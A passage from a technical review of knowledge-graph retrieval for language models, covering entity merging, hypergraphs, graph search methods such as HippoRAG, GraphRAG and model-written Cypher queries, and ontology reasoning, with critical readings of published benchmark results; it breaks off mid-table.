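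Curated graphs have this problem too, even though databases give every entry an identifier. The human gene *TP53* and its products have at least six common identifiers, some for the gene, one for a transcript (the RNA copied from the gene) and one for the protein. A builder should merge the gene identifiers but link the gene, transcript and protein, because they are different things. Mistakes are easy to miss because a program matching records that use different kinds of identifier raises no error and finds fewer matches, or none.

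A false merge can add unsupported facts to the graph. A bacterium eats valerate and makes a plastic that contains 3-hydroxyvalerate units, but the two names look alike and appear in the same papers. If a program merges them, the graph will contain the triple "propionate, raises, valerate", although the experiment measured 3-hydroxyvalerate in the plastic. A subtler false merge puts every PHBV sample under one node. That node would have melting points of both 174.0 °C and 164.1 °C, and nothing would show that they came from samples with different compositions.

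Chandak and colleagues deliberately merged similar disease concepts when they built PrimeKG. MONDO, the disease ontology they used, has 37 entries for autism, including "Autism, susceptibility to, 1" and "Autism, susceptibility to, 2", while clinical research has identified three subtypes. They first grouped diseases whose names differed only in a final number, Roman numeral or similar ending. They then compared the embeddings of the group names and approved by hand the merges of pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. The two steps reduced 22,205 disease concepts to 17,080.

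That rule works when the ending carries no clinical meaning, but it often does. SPOKE separates four numbered types of Alzheimer's disease and links type 2 to the gene *APOE* and type 4 to *PSEN2*. Dropping the numbers would obscure which gene goes with which type. The rule would do serious damage in polymer science, where a laboratory might well label its samples PHBV-2 and PHBV-27 after their 3HV content, so that only the number distinguishes them.

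Builders increasingly use language models to decide which names to merge. This saves a lot of work, but Kokash and colleagues warn that the decisions are hard to audit or reproduce, because vendors change their models and a model's output varies between runs.

### Keeping the conditions

The triple "propionate, raises, 3-hydroxyvalerate share" leaves out the bacterium, the doses and the size of the effect. Adding more triples does not necessarily restore these details. The graph could also hold "propionate, has dose, 4 g/L", "propionate, has dose, 8 g/L", "PHBV, has 3HV share, 48.4%" and "PHBV, has 3HV share, 72.0%". All four are correct, but they don't show which dose gave which share.

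A hypergraph solves this with hyperedges, which are links that can join more than two items. One hyperedge could hold *Salinivibrio*, glucose, propionate at 4 g/L, PHBV and 48.4% 3HV. Another could hold the measurement on cheese-whey fibres from the first section: PHBV, electrospun fibres, 40% 3HV, first heating, and peaks at 67.7 °C and 139.3 °C. Keeping "first heating" matters because melting a sample erases much of the effect of how it was made, so a second heating can give a different result.

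*HyperRAG* (Lien, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting a many-part fact into triples also makes searching harder, because the search has to rejoin the pieces. For example, finding what else was directed by directors who had worked on the same shows as Bruce Seth Green takes three steps in an ordinary graph and one in a hypergraph.

An ordinary graph can keep the parts together, however, if the builder gives each experiment its own node and links that node to everything involved. SPOKE does something similar for cells. Squamous epithelial cells express the gene *SALL1* in the tonsil but not in mucosa, so SPOKE has separate nodes for the same type of cell in different tissues. Searching such a graph is slower. If a fact has n parts and the question mentions k of them, the search has to follow up to n − k more links from each matching experiment, while a hyperedge returns all the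 parts at once. For a five-part fact and a question that mentions two of the parts, that means up to three extra links per experiment, which is worth it to keep the dose with its result.

The evidence that hypergraphs improve answers is mixed. Lien and colleagues replaced the hyperedges in their system with triples and tested both versions on a 1% subset of questions on 11 topics. They scored each question 1 if the correct answer came first, 1/2 if it came second and so on, and averaged the scores (mean reciprocal rank). The hypergraph scored 36.45% and the triples 34.15%. But the triples did better on four topics, including sport, where they scored 42.08% to the hypergraph's 31.04%. Because the results varied so much between topics and the sample was small, the average difference of 2.3 points may be due to chance. On two standard sets of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, HyperRAG's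 best version matched the reference answer 42.5% and 13.5% of the time. HippoRAG, an older system with an ordinary graph, matched it 49.5% and 14.5% of the time.

Khrouf and colleagues got a more favourable result with HyperGraphRAG, another hypergraph system. Its correctness scores were higher than those of a system that used triples: 9.54 against 6.96 on the novels, 9.37 against 8.65 on the textbooks, and 8.28 against 7.73 on the merger agreements. But HyperGraphRAG also added passages from an embedding search, and the two systems searched their graphs differently, so the hyperedges may not be the reason for the higher scores. None of these tests focuses on laboratory measurements, where keeping the conditions should help most.

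### Missing links

Every graph is incomplete, and missing facts do more damage on multi-hop questions. Suppose, for illustration, that extraction captures each fact with a probability of 80%. The chance that the graph contains every fact a question needs is then 80% for one fact, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) for two and 51% for three, assuming that omissions are independent and each fact appears in only one paper. If two papers report each fact, the chance of capturing it rises to 96%, and the chance of capturing both facts for the PHBV question rises to 92%.

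Extraction is therefore less likely to miss well-known facts, because many papers repeat them. It is most likely to miss facts that appear in a single paper, which are also the facts a language model is least likely to have learned in training. In a comparison described in a later section, about a third of the answer entities were missing from the extracted graphs.

Outdated links add up in the same way. In the partial PrimeKG rebuild, 11% of links disappeared in two years. If links disappeared at random at that rate, a path of two links would have a 79% chance of remaining intact. Real removals come in clusters, so some areas of the graph will be much less reliable than this and others will be almost unaffected.

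Curated graphs also have gaps from the start. Kokash and colleagues tried to reuse the Data Distillery graph, which combines more than 180 ontologies, to connect the features of diseases to chemical compounds through gene regulation. They found that it covered only parts of the data sets it drew on. PrimeKG's builders deliberately left facts out, for example by dropping genes with low expression in a tissue.

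A missing link is also ambiguous, since it could mean that researchers found no relation or that nobody recorded one. A graph can record negative findings, but few do so often. PrimeKG has 300,634 links for features that a disease has and 2,386 for features that it lacks, again counting both directions. A language model that treats every missing link as a "no" will state as fact that some real relations do not exist.

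### Using an ontology as a template

A builder can reduce some of these losses by deciding in advance what the model should extract. The ontology then serves as a form for the model to fill in. A later section covers the separate use of ontologies for logical inference.

One such system, OG-RAG (Sharma, Kumar and Li, 2025), gives GPT-4o an ontology and chunks of text up to 8,192 tokens long, and the model fills in the values. For the PHBV question, the ontology might specify that a culture has a bacterium, a feed and a dose and yields a plastic, and that a plastic has a 3HV share and a melting point. From the first made-up sentence, GPT-4o would fill in *Salinivibrio*, propionate, 4 g/L and 48.4%.

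The program then flattens the nested form into pairs of labels and values, such as "culture yields plastic with 3HV share: 48.4%". Pairs that belong to the same fact form a hyperedge, so the dose stays with its result. When a question arrives, the program compares the question's embedding with those of the labels and, separately, with those of the values, and takes the k closest pairs from each comparison. It then looks for a small set of hyperedges that contains all these pairs, repeatedly adding the hyperedge that covers the most remaining pairs until it has covered them all or reached a size limit. The language model receives these hyperedges as evidence.

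This way of choosing is not always optimal, although Sharma and colleagues describe it as such. Suppose the program needs pairs 1 to 6 and has three hyperedges, containing {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. It picks the third first because that one covers the most pairs, four, and then needs both of the others, when the first two alone would have been enough. The only harm is some redundant text in the prompt.

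They tested OG-RAG on news articles and on 85 documents by agricultural experts about growing soybean and wheat in India. Their abstract reports that, compared with baseline methods, it increased the recall of accurate facts by 55% and the correctness of answers by 40% across four language models. It also reports that people traced answers back to the evidence 30% faster. The abstract gives no starting scores, so a 40% increase could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 60% to 84%. Farming guides also suit a template unusually well because they are full of regions, seed varieties and seeding rates. Research papers contain more unexpected facts, and a fact with no place in the ontology is likely to be lost. For example, GPT-4o can't record the heating run if the PHBV ontology has no entry for it.

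Somebody also has to write the ontology, which Lien and colleagues see as the weakness of OG-RAG in fields that change quickly or have few resources. A language model can produce a draft, but *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text* (Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne, 2026) found that the drafts a single model produced from life insurance contracts were redundant and followed standard design patterns poorly. One modelling error was storing a payment as 5000, without a currency. The equivalent for PHBV would be storing a propionate dose as 4, which could mean grams per litre or a percentage. Dividing the work among four agents, with planning before any coding, improved the structure significantly but made the ontologies only modestly easier to query.

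### What happens without the source text

Da Cruz, Tavares and Belo (2025), in *Ontology Learning and Knowledge Graph Construction*, compared six set-ups, so the effect of the graph can be separated from that of the text. They used a single document, a successful grant application by the Portuguese company Granter.ai, which they translated into English. They wrote 20 questions about it and graded the answers by hand. Two of the graphs followed an ontology drawn from the application's text, and two followed one drawn from the structure of a database. In each pair, one graph contained only entities and relations, and the other also included passages of the original text.

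| Set-up | Correct | Incomplete | False | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Graph, ontology from text | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| The same, with passages | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Graph, ontology from database | 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with passages | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the passages to the graphs raised the share of correct answers from 15% to 90% with one ontology and from 20% to 90% with the other. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because all four ontology graphs used the same retriever. Differences this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. The two graphs without passages also produced five and four false answers, while embedding retrieval produced none. Extraction had evidently lost most of the information needed to answer the questions, and the answering model filled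 some of the gaps with errors.

The advantage of GraphRAG over embedding retrieval, 18 correct answers to 12, is much less certain. Ten of the 40 answers, 20 from each method, were not fully correct. If the two methods were equally good, those ten would split at least as unevenly as 2 and 8, in either direction, about 6.5% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.065), which is slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

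A paired test would be better because both methods answered the same questions, but da Cruz and colleagues do not report results question by question. Their totals are consistent with p ≈ 0.03, if embedding retrieval also failed on both of the questions that GraphRAG got wrong, and with p ≈ 0.11, if it answered both correctly.

Even if the gap were real, the links might not have caused it. GraphRAG used its default search and the embedding baseline used a different retriever, so the two probably sent different amounts of text to the model. The ontology graphs with passages also relied on embeddings to choose their starting nodes. The collection was a single grant application, short enough to fit in full in a current model's prompt.

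Da Cruz and colleagues conclude that the database ontology is the better choice, because it performed as well as the one built from text and needs building only once. Keeping the passages is even more worthwhile, because storing them takes almost no extra effort once an extraction program has processed them, and they still contain the doses, temperatures and doubts that the triples left out.

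## How a knowledge graph is searched, and how searches go wrong

A graph search starts from particular nodes, so a program must first identify the nodes the question is about. Researchers call this step entity linking, and mistakes in it cause many later errors.

### Entity linking

The program picks names out of the question and matches each one to a node. In the PHBV question, "melts at a lower temperature" should match the node "melting point". Exact string matching would miss this, so most systems compare embeddings of the names instead.

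Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024) did this for diseases in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*. Their system, KG-RAG, searches SPOKE, the large biomedical graph described earlier. GPT-3.5-Turbo extracts disease names from the question, and an encoder then finds the disease node with the closest embedding. These two steps found the right node 99.7% of the time. If GPT-3.5-Turbo finds no disease name, KG-RAG takes the five disease nodes closest to the whole question. Given the PHBV question, it would therefore retrieve facts about five diseases.

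Gene names are harder to link. In *NetMe 2.0*, Di Maria, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) tested linking tools on a standard set of gene names in biomedical text. PubTator, an established tool, found only 32% of the names, and 81% of the links it made were correct. Matching the text against an official list of gene names found 5%. Combining PubTator with their own tool found 43% of the names, but only 57% of the links were correct. A short question with one or two names is easier than a whole text, but designers face the same trade-off between missed names and wrong links.

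A wrong link can do more harm than a missed one, because a program can detect that a name has no link. If it links "PHBV" to PHB, the related plastic with no 3HV units, the facts it retrieves may all be true of PHB but won't help answer a question about PHBV.

The names in a question can also leave out much of its meaning. HippoRAG, a system from Ohio State University and Stanford, originally extracted only named entities from a question. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, examined 100 of the system's errors and attributed 48 to this step. For example, from "When was one internet browser's version of Windows 8 made accessible?" it extracted only "Windows 8". From the PHBV question, it might well extract "PHBV" and leave out the melting.

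Its successor, HippoRAG 2, compares the embedding of the whole question with those of triples. In *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025), this gave an average recall at 5 of 87.1% on three sets of multi-hop questions, compared with 74.6% for matching names in the question to nodes. Matching the whole question to single nodes gave only 59.6%, probably because questions and node names differ so much in length and detail.

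HippoRAG 2 also uses a language model to discard triples that look irrelevant. This filtering raised recall slightly overall but sometimes removed triples needed for the search. Among 100 failures, 7 had no phrase from the needed passages before filtering, and 26 had none after it.

### Collecting the neighbours of a node

The simplest search collects every triple that includes the starting node. Suppose a small made-up graph contains these three:

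- 3HV content, lowers, melting point
- crystal thickness, raises, melting point
- propionate, raises, 3HV content

A search from "melting point" collects the first two triples in one round. A second round starts from the nodes the first round reached and collects the propionate triple. The program then writes the triples as sentences and adds them to the prompt, which now contains both facts needed for the answer.

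In a real graph, the second round collects many more triples than the first. If every node has 50 links, one round collects 50 triples and two rounds collect about 2,500. Some nodes have far more links. In a graph built from PHBV papers, almost everything would be linked to "PHBV", so a search that started there could put most of the graph into the prompt.

KG-RAG limits the number of results by stopping after one round of search and pruning what it finds. When it was developed, SPOKE had grown to 42 million nodes and 160 million links. Soman and colleagues first excluded weaker evidence, such as treatments that had not reached phase 3 trials and gene–disease links found by text mining. KG-RAG then turned each remaining triple into a rough sentence, such as "disease hypertension associates Gene VHL", and compared its embedding with the question's. It kept sentences that had a cosine similarity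 above 0.5 and were in the top quarter for that disease, usually up to a limit of 150.

To test retrieval, Soman and colleagues wrote 100 questions from disease–gene links in SPOKE. They compared KG-RAG with a keyword index of the node names and with a language model that wrote database queries in Cypher. Then they repeated the test with the names in lower case.

| Method | Correct retrieval | With lower-case names | Average tokens per question |
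|---|---|---|---|
| KG-RAG | 97% | 97% | 3,693 |
| Model-written Cypher | 75% | 0% | 8,006 |
| Keyword index | 61% | 58% | 10,590 |

KG-RAG used 54% fewer tokens than the Cypher method, whose prompt had to include a description of the whole graph. The fall from 75% to 0% happened because the queries required an exact match with the stored name. Embedding the names would have prevented most of the fall, so the result supports careful entity linking more than it counts against database queries. The questions also came from SPOKE itself, which guaranteed that the graph held the answers.

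KG-RAG improved the answers too. On 306 multiple-choice questions drawn from other biomedical databases, accuracy rose from 31% to 53% for Llama-2-13b, from 63% to 79% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 68% to 74% for GPT-4. These models are now old, and each was compared only with the same model without retrieval.

Soman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5-Turbo with KG-RAG because it was worse at sticking to the supplied context. But their significance test treated 1,000 resamples of the same questions as independent data, which makes almost any difference look significant. The five-point gap on 306 questions could be due to chance.

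Pruning by similarity is risky for multi-hop questions, because it could discard the propionate triple just as embedding retrieval misses the feed passage. Writing each path as one sentence before scoring it ("propionate raises 3HV content, which lowers melting point") would help. KG-RAG avoids the problem only because it never takes a second step. Even so, it struggled to combine evidence on two diseases. In tuning tests with its better encoder, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones averaged 0.67 for questions about one disease and 0.40 for questions about two. (The overlap is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number in either.)

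### Spreading a score from the question's nodes

HippoRAG searches further without collecting everything on the way. It gives the question's nodes a score and lets the score spread along the links, using an algorithm called personalised PageRank. At each step, a node's score becomes

new score(i) = α × s(i) + (1 − α) × Σ score(j) ÷ links(j)

The sum covers every node j with a link to node i, and links(j) is the number of links j has. The starting score is divided among the question's nodes, and s(i) is node i's share, which is 0 for all other nodes. The restart probability α is the fraction of the score that returns to the question's nodes at every step. HippoRAG sets it to 0.5.

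In the made-up PHBV graph, with link directions ignored, all the score starts at "melting point". In the first step, half of it returns there. The other half goes to the two neighbours, 3HV content and crystal thickness, which get 0.25 each. Propionate gets its first share in the second step.

| Node | Start | After one step | After two steps | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting point | 1 | 0.500 | 0.688 | 0.622 |
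| 3HV content | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.178 |
| Crystal thickness | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Propionate | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.044 |

HippoRAG then ranks the original passages by adding up the scores of the nodes they mention. A passage that mentions propionate and 3HV content once each gets 0.044 + 0.178 = 0.222, even though it doesn't mention melting. It therefore ranks above a passage about crystal thickness alone. But any passage that mentions the melting point gets at least 0.622, so many such passages could still crowd the propionate passage out of the top five, as can happen in embedding retrieval.

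The method works better when a question has two starting nodes, because a node between them receives score from both. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues asked which drug treats chronic lymphocytic leukaemia by interacting with p53 in the cytosol, the fluid inside a cell. HippoRAG ranked the passage on chlorambucil first. An embedding retriever, ColBERTv2, returned passages on the leukaemia and on two other drugs. The researchers wrote this question by hand to show what the method can do, so the result doesn't show how often it works.

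Their comparison with simpler searches is stronger evidence. Averaged over three sets of multi-hop questions, recall at 5 was 72.9% with personalised PageRank, 56.2% when only the question's own nodes counted, and 59.2% when direct neighbours also received a small share of the score. Adding the neighbours reduced recall at 2 from 50.7% to 42.2%. Neighbours are evidently useful only if the search has a way of separating the good ones from the rest.

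The algorithm also limits the influence of heavily connected nodes. A node with 1,000 links passes a thousandth of its outgoing score along each link. HippoRAG also divides each starting node's share by the number of passages that mention it, so "PHBV" would count for less than a rarer name. Without that adjustment, average recall at 5 fell by two points.

The algorithm ignores the meaning of the links. It passes the score along a "raises" link just as it does along a "lowers" link, which Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues name as something to improve. Of the 100 HippoRAG errors, 24 occurred even though the system had extracted the right names and facts. HippoRAG 2 still had this problem. In half of its 100 failures, at least half of the linked phrases appeared in the needed documents, but the search did not rank all of those documents in the top five.

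An alternative is to search passages repeatedly, with a language model deciding after each round what to look for next. In the 2024 tests, this cost $1 to $3 and took 20 to 40 minutes per 1,000 questions, compared with $0.10 and 3 minutes for HippoRAG. Building HippoRAG's graph cost about $15 more per 10,000 passages, so the graph for a collection of that size would pay for itself after roughly 5,000 to 17,000 questions, which is a lot for a single laboratory.

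### Summarising clusters of nodes in advance

Some questions, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?", have no obvious starting node. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes GraphRAG, a method Microsoft designed for these questions. GraphRAG extracts a graph from text and uses the Leiden algorithm to divide it into clusters of closely connected nodes. It then divides each cluster into smaller ones until no further division is possible. A language model summarizes each cluster, starting with the smallest. In a polymer graph, one cluster might cover bacterial feeds and another thermal properties.

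In a global search, the program shuffles the summaries from one level and sorts them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program discards the answers rated 0 and adds the rest to a new prompt, starting with the most helpful, until the prompt is full. The model writes the final answer from that prompt.

This would be a wasteful way to answer the PHBV question, because the model would have to process summaries of the whole collection to find two facts. Microsoft warns that global search can be resource-intensive. The summaries also share the weakness of passage embeddings, because the system produces them before it receives the question. A summary of PHBV research could easily leave out a propionate dose that a user later needs.

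Local search suits the PHBV question better. According to Microsoft's *Local Search*, the program compares embeddings to find entities whose descriptions are close in meaning to the question. It then gathers linked entities, relations, cluster summaries and source passages, and ranks and trims them to fit one prompt. Including the passages is sensible because the graphs without them did badly in the Granter.ai test. A later section compares the accuracy of GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2 with that of embedding retrieval.

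All of these systems use embeddings to link names or rank facts, so graph retrieval and embedding retrieval overlap. HippoRAG also uses embeddings to add links between similar names, and HippoRAG 2 gives every passage a starting score based on its similarity to the question. If the filter leaves no triples, HippoRAG 2 returns the results of ordinary embedding retrieval instead of searching the graph. This happened in 18 of the 100 failures.

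### Having the model write a database query

The fourth method can work without embeddings. Graph databases accept queries in formal languages, of which Cypher and SPARQL are the most common. The model receives the question and the schema, writes a query and then answers from the rows that the database returns. For the PHBV question, it might write this in Cypher:

```
MATCH (f:Feed)-[:RAISES]->(c)-[:LOWERS]->(p {name: "melting point"})
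RETURN f.name, c.name
```

The round brackets stand for nodes, the square brackets for relations and the arrows for their direction. The database searches for any feed that raises something that lowers the melting point, and returns "propionate, 3HV content". If the graph also contains valerate as a feed that raises 3HV content, the database returns that too. SPARQL expresses the same pattern as two triples with blanks. The result includes every match in the graph and takes up a few words of the prompt, whereas retrieving two rounds of neighbours might take up thousands.

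This precision makes the method brittle. If the graph stores the name as "Melting point", with a capital, the query returns nothing. The medical agent in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026), covered in a later section, got no results while its model invented the names. Once the agent had embedding-based linking and examples of link direction, 82% of its queries returned something.

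Direction matters because reversing an arrow changes the query's meaning. With the first arrow reversed, the PHBV query would look for a feed that 3HV content raises, and find none. An empty result at least alerts the program to a problem. The error is harder to notice when the relation can hold in both directions. Proteins can activate other proteins, so a reversed query for what activates a given protein could return a plausible list of the proteins it activates.

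A valid query can also answer a different question from the one asked, and the database will not report an error. If the model leaves out the first half of the PHBV pattern and looks only for what lowers the melting point, the database correctly returns "3HV content", which is not something that can be fed to bacteria. If the model keeps both steps but leaves out the relation names, the results could include a feed that lowers 3HV content and so raises the melting point.

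Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 150 questions for five graphs covering drugs, genes, brain regions and mental functions, and checked whether each model's query was valid and returned the same result as a reference query. The last two columns give the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

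| Model | Valid query | Right result | Correct, one hop | Correct, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 91% | 95% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 92% | 86% | 90% | 72% |
| Llama 3 | 87% | 72% | 88% | 55% |
| Qwen | 85% | 70% | 86% | 54% |

About one in 20 of GPT-5.1's valid queries returned the wrong result, compared with about one in six for Llama 3. The weaker models also scored more than 30 points lower on multi-hop questions, which graphs are supposed to help with, than on one-hop questions. These figures need some caution because Sarabadani and colleagues also report that BioGPT, a 2022 model built to generate biomedical text, wrote valid queries 89% of the time, more often than Llama 3, which is hard to believe.

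Designers can avoid many of these errors by writing the queries themselves and leaving blanks for the names. *Open Biomedical Knowledge Graphs at Scale* (2026) tested this for AI agents on 40 pharmacology questions about three connected graphs. Prepared queries gave 39 correct answers, compared with 34 when GPT-4o wrote its own Cypher using the full schema and some examples. The prepared queries took 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4o.

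The five-question difference is suggestive but not conclusive. A paired test gives p ≈ 0.06 even if GPT-4o also failed the one question that the prepared queries got wrong. The same team wrote both the prepared queries and the test questions, so the queries may fit the questions unusually well. Nobody can prepare a query for a question they did not foresee, which is a serious limitation in research.

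A person can check the query for an unforeseen question. In the tests in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), users could request up to two amendments to a model's Cypher query. The graphs covered mathematical software and a population of wild spotted hyenas. A program can also check a query against an ontology, as described in the next section.

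### Queries and similarity search on the same graph

Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph retrieval augmented large language models*, compared query writing with similarity search on the same graph, which covered rare genetic diseases that affect the face. They built the graph from 509 papers, using software to extract names and identifying the relations by hand. It had 6,143 nodes and 19,282 links.

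In one set-up, the language model wrote Cypher queries. In the other, a smaller model picked out the names in the question, and the program added them to the graph and computed embeddings that reflect how nodes are connected. It then retrieved the closest nodes and their neighbours. Neither set-up searched the text of the papers, so the study compares two ways of searching a graph and does not show whether a graph was needed.

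The diagnostic questions gave a patient's age, sex, ethnicity, mutation and facial features. One hundred cases, taken from published papers, were already in the graph, while another hundred, from the expert-curated database GestaltMatcher, were not. Song and colleagues asked each question both with four answer options and with none, repeated it five times and graded the answers by hand. The table gives average accuracy for all eight models and for the seven other than Gemini-pro, an early Google model.

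| Cases and format | No retrieval, 8 models | Cypher, 8 models | Similarity, 8 models | Cypher, 7 models | Similarity, 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the graph, four options | 75.0% | 87.9% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| In the graph, no options | 54.6% | 75.7% | 87.7% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Not in the graph, four options | 71.4% | 75.0% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 84.7% |
| Not in the graph, no options | 41.8% | 48.3% | 63.6% | 55.1% | 65.6% |

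Gemini-pro is the only model that Song and colleagues describe as too weak to write queries. Without answer options, it correctly diagnosed 1.2% of the cases in the graph when using Cypher, compared with 25.2% without retrieval and 86.0% with similarity search. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku could write queries, but on the same questions they scored 8 and 10 percentage points lower with Cypher than with similarity search. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better with Cypher.

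Without Gemini-pro, the two methods are about equal on cases in the graph. Much of that test is lookup, because the graph already linked those patients' mutations and features to diseases. Similarity search does clearly better on the other cases, probably because it can return a near match when no exact one exists. A correct Cypher query for a mutation missing from the graph returns nothing.

Similarity search can also retrieve evidence about the wrong gene. Song and colleagues see an advantage in the similar embeddings of the genes *ARID1A* and *ARID1B*, which a Cypher query treats as entirely distinct. But a doctor who asks about one gene may not want evidence about the other.

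Retrieval also made the answers more repeatable. Consistency here means the share of the five repeats that gave the most common answer, so a system that gives the same wrong diagnosis five times scores 100%. With either method, GPT-4o's consistency was about 99% with answer options and 96% without. Song and colleagues contradict themselves about which method scored slightly higher.

They tested three GPT models at six temperature settings from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Retrieval reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the settings by an average of 54%. For GPT-4o, on cases that were in the graph and had no answer options, it fell from 2.3 points to 0.4 with Cypher and 0.8 with similarity search. The variation was small even without retrieval, and each question ran only once per setting, so some of it was probably due to chance differences between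 runs.

In a separate test, Song and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo 100 questions about how genes, diseases and facial features are related. They measured coverage, the share of the items in a reference answer that the model mentioned. For links between features and genes, coverage was 10.7% without retrieval, 30.2% with Cypher and 40.0% with similarity search. The model's Cypher queries usually followed only the direct link from a gene to a feature and missed the longer path through a variant and a disease, although Cypher can express that path in one line. Cypher did slightly better than similarity search only on synonyms for facial features (88.2% to 86.5%), where a single exact link is enough.

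## Using an ontology to infer facts and to check answers

Unlike a plain list of triples, an ontology contains axioms, which are rules about classes of things. A program called a reasoner can combine these axioms to derive facts that nobody stored. The axioms can also expose some faulty database queries. For example, a query for the melting point of a bacterium would break a rule that only materials have melting points.

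### From stated axioms to an unstated fact

Most scientific ontologies use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which is based on a family of formal languages called description logic. Two pieces of notation are enough for an example. A ⊑ B means that every A is a B, and ∃r.B stands for anything that has the relation r to at least one B. A made-up ontology for PHBV might contain four axioms:

1. valerate ⊑ 3HV precursor
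2. 3HV precursor ⊑ ∃raises.3HV content
3. 3HV content ⊑ ∃lowers.melting point
4. raises ∘ lowers ⊑ lowers

The last axiom is about relations. If one thing raises a second, and the second lowers a third, then the first lowers the third.

From axioms 1 and 2, the reasoner derives valerate ⊑ ∃raises.3HV content. Adding axioms 3 and 4 gives valerate ⊑ ∃lowers.melting point, although no axiom mentions valerate and melting points together. If someone later adds propionate as a 3HV precursor, the same conclusion follows for propionate. A list of triples would need a separate entry for the effect of each precursor.

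However, description logic cannot express "generally", so the reasoner would treat axiom 3 as true without exception, although the *Halomonas* plastics did not always follow it. Ontologies are therefore better suited to definitions and part-whole relations than to experimental trends. The Gene Ontology, which describes what gene products do and where they are found, contains many axioms about definitions and part-whole relations. Tawfiq, Kulmanov and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations*, give the example that a protein in the nucleolus must also be in the nucleus, because the nucleolus is part of the nucleus. They used a reasoner called ELK to find 5,038 pairs in which one biological function has another as a necessary part, including pairs that no single axiom states.

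Older language models were bad at doing this logic themselves. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *OntoURL*, tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters on 40 ontologies. The models identified stated relations between classes 84% to 94% of the time, but scored only 51% to 69% on true-or-false questions in description logic, where guessing would score about 50%. Size hardly helped, as the 3-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5 scored 67.9% and 68.4%. Current models probably do much better, but a reasoner is exact and takes little compute, so there is little reason to leave this step to a language model.

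### Why "not entailed" does not mean false

A statement is entailed if it must be true whenever the axioms are true. If the made-up ontology lacked axiom 1, the reasoner would return "not entailed" when asked whether valerate raises 3HV content, even though valerate does raise it.

OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact may be true or false. Many ordinary databases instead treat a missing fact as false. For example, a search for a Tuesday flight to Oslo returns "no such flight" if the airline's database doesn't contain one. This is reasonable when the airline records all its flights, but no ontology records all of chemistry.

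A reasoner can prove a statement false only if an axiom rules it out. A disjointness axiom, for example, states that two classes have no members in common. If plastics and feed ingredients are disjoint and PHBV is a plastic, then PHBV is not a feed ingredient. A statement that is not entailed may still be true, just as a relationship missing from a graph may still exist.

### Giving a language model a reasoner

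Yang, Chen and Gao (2026) combine a reasoner with a language model in *OA-RAG*, a three-stage system. OG-RAG, described earlier, does not do this kind of inference.

The model first answers without the ontology. One exam question describes a patient with severe liver damage five days after an appendectomy with general anaesthesia and a blood transfusion. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attributed the damage to the transfusion. Its explanation was that red blood cells had broken down and released toxic haemoglobin.

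Next, the model can query the ontology up to ten times in a simplified form of SPARQL, with three main commands:

- DESCRIBE returns the record of a concept, including its definition, parent concepts and stated relations.
- ASK checks whether the axioms entail a statement.
- SELECT lists the concepts that satisfy a set of conditions.

A reasoner works out the entailed statements in advance, so ASK and SELECT cover inferred facts as well as stated ones. If the model uses an unknown name, the program suggests the five closest names in the ontology. If SELECT finds nothing, the program searches the concept records by keyword for candidates, because some facts appear only in the written definitions. The prompt explains the open-world assumption and instructs the model to judge a "not entailed" statement from the records and its own knowledge. In the liver case, the model's fourth query retrieved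 the record for "Halothane hepatitis", which lists the anaesthetic halothane as the cause.

In the final stage, the program discards failed queries and empty results, and gives the model the remaining results along with its draft answer. Qwen changed its answer to a side effect of the anaesthetic, which was correct. The model then lists the results it relied on and chooses a grounding level:

| Level | Meaning |
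|---|---|
| Entailed | The answer follows from the results by strict logic |
| Supported | The answer is a reasonable inference, perhaps using the model's own knowledge |
| Related | The results are relevant but not enough to reach the answer |
| Unrelated | The results have no bearing on the answer |

The language model chooses this level, not the reasoner, so "entailed" is the model's opinion about its evidence and not a proof.

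### Three tests of OA-RAG

Yang and colleagues used the Gene Ontology, the food ontology FoodOn and the clinical ontology SNOMED CT. For the first test, they generated 1,500 questions from statements that follow from the ontologies' axioms. Each multiple-choice question omits one part of a statement and has six options, up to three of them correct. The answer to each open question is a concept that meets two to four conditions, such as a biological process that negatively regulates signalling and regulates a particular receptor pathway.

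The second test reused nearly all of these questions, but Yang and colleagues first moved many of the facts from the axioms into the written definitions, where the reasoner could not use them. The third test used SNOMED CT as the ontology and had 6,781 questions from medical exams and research abstracts.

The table gives accuracy with Qwen3.5-9B. The last column averages the six sets of medical questions.

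| Method | Test 1, choice | Test 1, open | Test 2, choice | Test 2, open | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
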